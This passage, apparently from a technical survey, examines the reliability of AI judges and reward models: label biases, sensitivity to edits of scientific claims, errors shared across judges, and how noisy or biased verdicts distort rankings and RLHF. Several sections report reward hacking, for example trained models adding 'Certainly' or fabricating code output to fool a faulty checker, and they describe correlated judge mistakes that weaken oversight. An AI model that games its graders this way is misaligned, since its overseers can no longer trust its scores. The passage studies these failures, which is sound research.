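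The other analysis looked at verdicts where two judges had steady readings on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one reading conflicted. Different weights could explain these disagreements, but so could inconsistency, unmeasured qualities or different views of how much the responses differed. The rate fell to 7.5% when Cao and colleagues required 40 shared readings, although one response may also have been more clearly better in those pairs.

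### When is a weight wrong?

Different weights aren't necessarily wrong, because how well a cue predicts the reference verdict depends on the dataset. Choosing the longer response matches the reference verdict 79% of the time in Nectar, one of the 17 datasets, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that gives a positive weight to length would therefore look well calibrated on Nectar and badly biased on PPE Best-of-K. Correctness is a safer cue, since choosing the response that a judge considered more correct did better than chance in all 17 datasets.

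Some of the judges' weights were wrong by the standard of these reference verdicts. Fitting new weights to the verdicts in each dataset, without changing how the judges read the responses, raised their average agreement with the verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%. But the reference verdicts may themselves favor responses for superficial qualities.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. Given both responses in a pair, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the reference verdicts in four public datasets, where guessing would match 50%. The best result was 67.4%, on the human votes in MT-Bench.

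RewardBench shows how difficult it is to remove such patterns. It was designed to keep judges from succeeding by always choosing the longer response, but the shorter response is the right choice in 59.7% of its pairs. A judge that always chose the shorter response would therefore do better than chance.

Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so counting words can predict votes even when voters are judging substance. These results therefore don't prove that the people who voted in MT-Bench cared mostly about appearance. Still, a judge may agree with the votes well above chance while giving little weight to what the answers say.

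### Labels that should not matter

Researchers can get around imperfect reference verdicts by adding a cue that carries no information. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges compare responses with invented labels, which might attribute the first response to a human expert and the second to a language model. They then swapped the labels and left the responses unchanged. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories at temperature zero.

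On average, swapping the labels changed how often the judges picked the first response by about 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 for stories. The judges tended to prefer responses labelled as written by experts, by people rather than language models, by older authors, by educated authors, and in 2025 rather than 1950. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

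The table shows the results when labels described one story's author as educated and the other's as uneducated. The last column gives the share of the judges' written explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Shift towards the "educated" author | Explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 points | 5.5% |
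| Gemma 3 27B | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 points | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 points | 1.5% |

Rerunning these judges would not have revealed this steady bias, and reading their explanations would rarely have helped. An explanation that mentions a label doesn't show that the label affected the judge's choice. On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

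Whether these weights are mistakes depends partly on what the judges could know. Outside the experiment, an expert's answer probably is more accurate on average, and the judges could not have known that the labels were false. Relying on a label makes less sense when the judge can read the whole answer, and even less for a story, because a writer's education is a weak guide to the story's quality. For the factual questions, the judges were instructed to consider correctness and clarity, and the instructions did not mention authorship.

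All six judges are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current models, but the same inexpensive method still applies. Because the labels are unrelated to the responses, any systematic shift must come from the labels, whereas a regression on natural responses can confuse a cue with others that accompany it.

### Changes that should matter

A good judge must do more than ignore irrelevant cues, because a judge that gave every response the same score would ignore them perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often the same seven judges changed their verdict after a harmless edit and how often they changed it after an edit that made a claim less justified.

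The judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits broadened a claim, for example from "some patients" to "all patients", and others made it sound more certain, for example from "may reduce" to "reduces". Harmless edits changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses. Three people, who didn't know which version was the original, decided whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed. Of the 478 edits, 342 had the intended effect and were clear enough to use.

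Each judge graded the claims on a scale, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off to turn its grades into verdicts. They compared judges at cut-offs where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. Arbitrary cut-offs would have made the comparison unfair, because the cut-off affects which edits change a judge's verdict.

At those cut-offs, the judges changed 5.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits and only 31.9% after edits that made a claim less justified. The table gives the average for each kind of edit, with invented examples.

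| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantity | "some patients" to "all patients" | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring subject | "in mice" to "in mammals" | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | delete "at low doses" | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a rule | "reduced pain" to "reduces pain" | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | "women over 60" to "adults" | 29.9% |
| Add emphasis | "reduces" to "substantially reduces" | 23.5% |
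| Remove a hedge | "may reduce" to "reduces" | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | | 8.4% |
| Change the formality | | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | | 2.9% |

All seven judges responded more to claims that were too broad (38.3% on average) than to claims that sounded too certain (26.2%). Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the typical edit of each kind changed the sentence's length by about 5%.

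Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the most damaging edits, 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout to the fewest, 9.3%. Llama 4 Scout was also one of the two most stable judges, changing its verdict on only 2.1% of harmless edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least likely of the seven to give a sentence the same grade twice. A team that chose its judge by repeat reliability could easily have picked the worse one for this task. (Inconsistency can't explain most of Claude Haiku 4.5's result, since it changed only 8.3% of its verdicts after harmless edits.)

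These figures don't separate what the judges notice from how much weight they give it. A judge that keeps its verdict after the word "may" is removed could have overlooked the change, considered it unimportant, or lowered its grade by too little to cross the cut-off, so 31.9% may understate how often the judges noticed something. The stability figure doesn't cover padding. Chen and colleagues dropped edits that added explanatory words because the three annotators could not agree on whether those edits left a claim unchanged.

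### Mistakes that judges share

So far the judges have mostly differed from one another, but they can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Sharing a wrong weight on a measured cue raises G, while sharing an error that the cues don't capture raises C, the unmodelled agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it bases the agreement to expect by chance on the models' accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In a simplified form, for two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions with $k$ options, the expected agreement is

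$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they should agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, the measure is 0.28, so they pick the same wrong answers more often than independent models would. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Like C, it measures leftover agreement, but it removes the agreement explained by accuracy rather than by a set of cues.

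Nine AI judges then marked written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

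A likely reason is that a judge accepts a false answer when it holds the same false belief. The judge would then be failing to recognize the error, even though it may give correctness a lot of weight. Similar models may also write in a similar style, and Goel and colleagues stress that they found a correlation without establishing its cause.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but if the trend still holds, three strong judges from three companies provide less evidence than three independent judges would.

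### When judges agree with each other more than people do

A more recent example is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a small study in which GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its analyses with the court's own reasoning and rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each of four legal steps.

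The AI judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings fit a pattern shared by the models rather than human judgment.

The students' low alpha makes this conclusion less secure. Most of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and two students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When nearly everything gets a high rating, even small differences make alpha low. It also means that the students' average is an unreliable standard. If we treat 0.09 as the correlation between two students, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23:

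$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a judge that matched the students' shared view perfectly would then correlate with their average at only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks considerably better against that limit, though Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still low. The estimate is rough because alpha also counts differences in harshness as disagreement, but it suggests that noise among the students explains much of the apparent gap.

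The AI judges did not always agree with each other more than the students did. Their alpha for how concise the analyses were was 0.08, compared with 0.11 for the students. Both groups ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The clearest sign of a different policy is in the ratings of the hardest legal step, deciding whether restricting someone's speech was necessary in a democratic society. The students found the most serious weaknesses there, while the AI judges gave their lowest ratings to a different step for two of the three prompts.

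### Knowing a fact without using it

A judge can also have the right information and fail to use it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. Comparing a model's two estimates gave the right answer substantially more often than asking it to choose. Some of the smallest models chose barely better than chance, although their estimates contained useful knowledge.

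The researchers examined three shortcuts: the order of the two names, how famous each thing was, and how closely its name was associated with words such as "longest". Famous rivers are often long, so a model that picks the more famous one may look knowledgeable. To separate shortcuts from knowledge, the researchers built a balanced set of questions in which each shortcut and the model's own estimates pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, in every combination.

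Order was the strongest of the three shortcuts. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. A logistic regression on the shortcuts predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own estimates did. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their estimates, especially when those estimates were accurate. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not rely more on their estimates when they were accurate. As a result, some smaller models made worse choices than larger ones despite having better estimates.

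The comparison may slightly favour the estimates, since Lehmann and colleagues used the most confident of three estimates but averaged the choices over twelve versions of each question. The models were also small by current standards, and comparing rivers is simpler than grading an essay. But a judge might do the same in the temperature question, correctly converting 350 °F when asked and still picking the polished answer that says 194 °C.

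In that case, the judge would seem to perceive correctness well when asked about it separately, but a regression on its verdicts would give correctness too little weight. Unlike the judges who disagreed about which final answer was right, this judge knows the fact but leaves it out of its verdict. When Lehmann and colleagues let the models reason in writing before choosing, the choices followed the estimates more closely at every model size, and the gap between small and large models narrowed.

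## What does each error do to reward models and rankings?

Random flips make the differences between models look smaller, so researchers need more labels to measure them, but the models usually stay in the right order. Wrong weights bias the result in one direction, and more labels don't correct this. When verdicts serve as training data, a model can average out many random flips, but it will learn a consistent wrong preference and may apply it more strongly than the graders did.

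### Random flips in a win share

Suppose a judge that never slipped would prefer model A's answer to model B's on a share *p* of prompts, and each actual verdict has a chance ε of flipping. A's observed share combines the wins that didn't flip with the losses that did:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula for judges that make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

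The small OpenAI models that judged the same pairs 50 times disagreed with their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. At that flip rate, a true win share of 60% appears as 57.3%, and one of 55% appears as 53.6%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.6, but the order stays the same, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

Anyone who knows ε can recover *p* by subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 0.728 also makes the sampling error 1.37 times as large. The same precision then takes about 1.9 times as many labels, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If 40% of verdicts flipped, it would take 25 times as many. The recovered share is what this judge would report if it were consistent, which may still differ from what people prefer.

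### Errors that favour one model

Now suppose the judge never slips, but on one pair in five it picks the longer answer regardless of quality. Model B is better and should win 55% of the time, but A writes the longer answer in 80% of pairs. If length is unrelated to quality, A's observed share is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 52%, so A wrongly ranks ahead of B. As with the Chatbot Arena matches described earlier, more data would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for A's share would run from 51% to 53%.

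The damage from a wrong weight depends on how much the two models' answers differ in length. If each model wrote the longer answer half the time, A's share would be 46%, the same as with random flips at a rate of 10%. So a wrong weight can be harmless in one comparison and reverse the result of another.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two AI judges reversed the ranking of two models on real answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma. One judge's acceptance rate was 38 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when grading Qwen, but only 9 points higher when grading Gemma. Correcting the scores as if each judge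 had the same error rates on both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

### Why more prompts don't fix the judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of this error remains as a benchmark grows. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The error variance in a comparison of systems is

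$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system×item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system×item×judge}}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

for $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. Inconsistency is in the last term, which shrinks as the benchmark adds items. The second term covers a judge's stable preference for some systems over others. It contains no $n_i$, so with one judge it stays the same size even if the benchmark has a million items. Reliability then can't rise above

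$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}$$

With six current judges, this ceiling was 0.92 for Arena-Hard prompts, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.80 for MT-Bench. Including an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered the MT-Bench figure to 0.60. In a separate test with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, a single judge needed 77 items to reach a reliability of 0.75 and could not have reached 0.80 with any number of items. Two judges needed 30 items to reach 0.75.

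Published improvements are often too small for a single judge to detect reliably. Anand collected 17 claimed gains on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. All were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that one judge from the panel of nine could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 questions.

The ceiling nearly disappears when judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. In a smaller test, four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini in both orders, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. A benchmark that always lists the new system first could report a gain of that size for a system that is no better. A bias that all the judges share would still not lower the ceiling.

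### Scale and direction in a reward model

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model. It has the same form as the logistic regression used earlier for graders' choices, with the gap between two rewards in place of the weighted cues. Training fits the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. If 75% of graders prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The table shows how three such gaps change when 13.6% of verdicts flip at random.

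| True preference | Reward gap | Observed preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53.6% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 68.2% | 0.76 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 82.8% | 1.57 |

Noise that flips finished verdicts shrinks every gap between outputs, the largest ones most, but doesn't change the sign of any. If the noise instead disturbs each comparison before the verdict, all gaps can shrink by the same factor. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise in each comparison lowers a grader's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

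Smaller gaps make the next stage of training more cautious. Developers usually reward a language model for high scores but penalize it for straying from its original behaviour. The best possible result gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{original}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer could undo it by halving β. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that rewards need only rank the responses correctly for this training to improve on the original model. They also show that certain training objectives, though not the usual one, can learn such a ranking from randomly flipped labels.

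Wrong weights change the ranking. If noise halves Ana's weights from 1 for polish and 3 for correctness to 0.5 and 1.5, the polished answer with the wrong temperature still loses, but by 0.5 points instead of 1. A reward model trained on Ben's verdicts, which weight polish and correctness equally, scores the polished answer 1 point higher than the correct one, and no choice of β changes that. The language model can then earn more reward by adding polish, which is probably easier than getting the arithmetic right.

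Training can amplify even a slight bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose state while rating moves their preference on some pair from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the favoured response higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With β at 0.1, the formula above multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the original model produced the two responses equally often, the trained model would choose the favoured one 77% of the time. Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, so a bias this small matters most between responses that are otherwise about equally good.

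Testing the reward model on more verdicts from the same graders won't reveal the problem. In the preference data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the longer response was preferred in 58% of pairs, so a reward model can raise its measured accuracy by favouring longer responses.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. If the judge has a consistent bias toward longer or more flattering responses, a language model can learn to write them. The noise is different each time, so the model can't learn to produce responses whose scores it reliably raises.

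### When random flips do more than shrink

The formula for flips assumes they are equally likely on every pair, but people and AI judges flip mostly on close ones, which can make flips less harmful. Suppose 30% of pairs are close, the judge flips 45% of the verdicts on those and none on the others, and each model is slightly better on half of the close pairs. The overall flip rate is about 13.6%, as before, but the flips cancel, so a 60% win share still appears as 60%.

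Flips on close pairs also carry information. If graders prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, a reward model can learn that B and C are nearly equal. If the graders never wavered, every preference would be 100%, and the model would learn the order of the three responses but not how far apart they are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the trend predicted by theory, though less closely. The theory also predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

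Flips can reverse a ranking if their rate differs by topic. Suppose half of a benchmark is about cooking, where model A deserves to beat model B 60% of the time, and half is about chemistry, where A deserves to win only 35% of the time. A should win 47.5% of comparisons overall and rank below B. If the judge flips 5% of cooking verdicts and 35% of chemistry verdicts, A's observed win rates are 59% and 45.5%, which average to 52.3% and put A ahead. The flips were random within each topic, but they hid most of B's advantage in chemistry.

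Differences in consistency between annotators have a similar effect on a reward model. If Ana flips 5% of her verdicts and Ben flips 35% of his, the flips scale her preferences by 0.9 and his by 0.3. Her preferences then count about three times as much as his in the pooled data, so Ben's inconsistency changes the direction of the learned rewards as well as their scale. Strong preferences can't be distinguished from low noise using a grader's choices alone, so the reward model can't correct for this without repeated verdicts or some other measure of consistency.

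Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) show in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that methods built for evenly spread noise can fail when the noise depends on features of the items. In simulated robot-control tasks, a leading noise-resistant method often did worse than one with no noise removal.

Finally, a reward model with too little data can learn random flips as if they were preferences. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant features, such as the use of semicolons, and for each one there are 20 pairs in which only one response has it. If the verdicts on those pairs are pure chance, about 12 of the features will still be on the winning response at least 14 times out of 20, or on the losing response at least 14 times. A reward model that learns one of these chance patterns has a fixed bias that the language model can exploit. More labels would reduce this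 bias, but not a bias that comes from a wrong weight in the graders' own policies.

### Experiments with wrong labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested these effects by deliberately corrupting the labels used to train reward models. The models scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench when 25% of the labels were arbitrary, 0.757 at 50% and 0.722 at 75%. The score fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were arbitrary. Shifting labels systematically along the rating scale did little harm, but such a shift is a difference in level rather than a wrong weight.

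One-sided errors can matter even when there are far fewer of them. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped 6.56% of the training labels to create a length bias. It then used a detection method to flag the most harmful labels, and reversing them raised the reward model's accuracy by up to 14% on pairs where the preferred answer was concise. Some of that gain may have come from correcting biased labels that were already in the data.

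Other experiments replace the reward model with a checker that marks each of a language model's answers right or wrong, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals and gave the checker different faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Final accuracy fell much further when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives it as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

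When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to the start of correct reasoning. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the truth did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker began with fewer errors.

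Random errors can sometimes do serious damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning continues as long as a checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If verdicts on right and wrong answers are flipped at the same rate, ε, the difference between the two acceptance rates is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrinks a win share. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, well within the range where the theory predicts only slower learning. An experiment's design can also make training look more tolerant of errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the controlled flips changed each time a prompt was repeated, and the paper notes that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

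### What a model learns from an AI judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied real judges' errors in 814 training runs. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

When a grader's errors had no pattern, the model learned to exploit them only on the training questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorized which ones were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

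A judge's errors about one kind of question can spread to other questions of that kind. A strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, although none of those questions had been in the training data. The judge had still scored the rejected answers as likely to be right. For the Roman Republic, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right, but its cut-off was 98%.

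To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When random rejections made the models abstain as often as the strict judges' verdicts had, Llama still lost 50% of the former capitals and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19%.

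A judge's accuracy and repeat reliability don't fully predict how well it trains a model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with AI judges checking each answer against a list of criteria. For each criterion, the judges gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy.

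The ratings were more repeatable in most settings, but they also produced fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same score. A judge that can't distinguish good answers from slightly better ones may therefore contribute little to training, even if its verdicts are accurate and consistent.

Repeatability alone wasn't enough to produce the best models either. Judges were most repeatable when they gave a verdict without explanation, but this produced the best model in only three of 16 settings. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it was best in 12. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. GPT-OSS-120B also both graded the trained models and helped set the standard for accuracy.

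## What reduces inconsistency?

Averaging several verdicts on the same response is the most dependable way to reduce inconsistency. When the verdicts come from different graders, averaging also cancels out some of their individual preferences. Detailed scoring criteria have a smaller and less predictable effect on how consistently graders repeat their verdicts, although they can improve verdicts in other ways.

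### Averaging repeated scores

Suppose an AI judge scores the same response several times. If its lapses are independent, averaging *k* scores divides their variance by *k*. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the repeat reliability of a single score. For a judge with ρ = 0.60, three runs give a reliability of (3 × 0.60)/(1 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.82. Five runs give 0.88 and ten give 0.94, so each extra run adds less than the one before.

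Averaging repeated scores improves accuracy less than reliability. If the judge's single scores correlate at 0.50 with a reference standard, the average of three will correlate with it at about 0.58. Even unlimited runs can't raise the correlation above 0.50/√0.60, or about 0.65, by the earlier correction for inconsistency.

*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the formula on people's ratings of how similar two words are. The study collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then repeated this with new ratings. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings reached 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged. Many different people supplied the ratings, so averaging cancelled out their personal opinions as well as their lapses.

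The formula works only if the error variance falls in exact proportion to the number of measurements, as *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) states. It won't if Ana remembers her first score and repeats it. Averaging also won't help with an AI judge that returns the same score every time at temperature zero. Letting the judge's scores vary and then averaging them can be better. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found that the average of five sampled scores from GPT-4o correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with 0.635 for its single most likely output.

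### Majority votes and verdict probabilities

Researchers usually combine repeated choices between two responses by majority vote. If a judge picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will pick it about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if the judge picks it only 40% of the time, the majority will pick it about 35% of the time.

A collection of pairs normally includes some that the judge usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 20 pairs out of 100 and picks the better response 90% of the time on the other 80. Its accuracy is 72% with one run and 78% with a majority vote of three runs. Adding more runs can't raise it above 80%.

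Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often repeated runs of a judge make the same errors. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons, the correlation between the errors of different runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Extra votes from the Qwen3 judges therefore added almost nothing. Five votes raised the accuracy of the smallest one from 46.3% to only 48.2%. (A judge that is wrong more often than right is a poor candidate for voting anyway, so the correlations are better evidence.)

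Wong and Paritosh point out that no formula like Spearman–Brown's is known for majority votes. A team therefore has to test on its own material how many trials it takes for the majority verdict to settle. Yagubyan did this and found that the majority verdict from 11 trials usually matched the one from 50.

Majority votes also discard information when the verdicts are scores. If a judge sometimes gives a 4 and sometimes a 5, its scores can average 4.5, but a majority vote must return 4 or 5. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, a majority vote of GPT-4o's five scores correlated with human scores at 0.647, compared with 0.666 for the average.

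With some models, researchers can get nearly the same benefit from a single run by reading the probability of each possible score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, but their average scores are 4.4 and 4.1. If the judge doesn't reason in writing, the average of many sampled runs would approach these same values.

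Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. The probability-weighted average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of them. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time without written reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Part of the gain came from the 17% of pairs whose most likely scores were tied, on which the average was 72% accurate.

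The method works less well when the judge reasons before scoring. On MT-Bench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.116 to 0.041 when it wrote an explanation first. Those probabilities depend on the reasoning already written, and another run might follow a different line of reasoning. They therefore understate the judge's inconsistency, so repeated runs are safer. Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities.

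### Averaging different graders

Averaging repeated runs of one grader leaves its stable quirks in place, whereas averaging over different graders reduces both quirks and lapses. In Sunkavalli's data on the Brazilian essays, a single score has a reliability of 0.72 for ranking essays in a way that would hold for other judges too. By our calculation from Sunkavalli's variance components, averaging three runs of one judge would raise the reliability to 0.77, and averaging one run from each of three judges would raise it to 0.89.

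*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten fairly recent models on rating how toxic or how positive sentences were. Averaging the ratings of three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the judges' deviations had been independent and equal in size, averaging would have reduced them by 42% (1 − 1/√3), so the deviations were mostly specific to each judge.

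Choosing the best judge would have been difficult. Of the ten judges, GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups but ranked as low as ninth in two others. The set-ups differed only in the rating scale and the amount of detail in the prompt.

The Spearman–Brown formula also applies to different graders, with the typical correlation between two of them in place of repeat reliability. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), six AI judges checked medical answers against fixed criteria. Reliability was 0.553 for one judge and 0.881 for the panel, which matches the formula, but this isn't an independent test because the two figures are forms of the same statistic. For a panel of five, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats the formula's result as an upper bound, because the formula assumes that the judges are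 interchangeable.

Such a figure counts shared mistakes as agreement. Researchers can express the damage from them as a number of independent votes:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

Here *c* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a *c* of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style did not eliminate their shared errors.

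### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the number of scores needed. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating the judges instead. With five judges and five answers per question, each judge scores one of the answers. All the judges then contribute equally to a model's total, so their *offsets* (how far each judge's average for that model is above or below the panel's) add up to zero.

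With *n* questions and *B* scores per question, picking a judge at random for each answer gives the model's benchmark score a variance of

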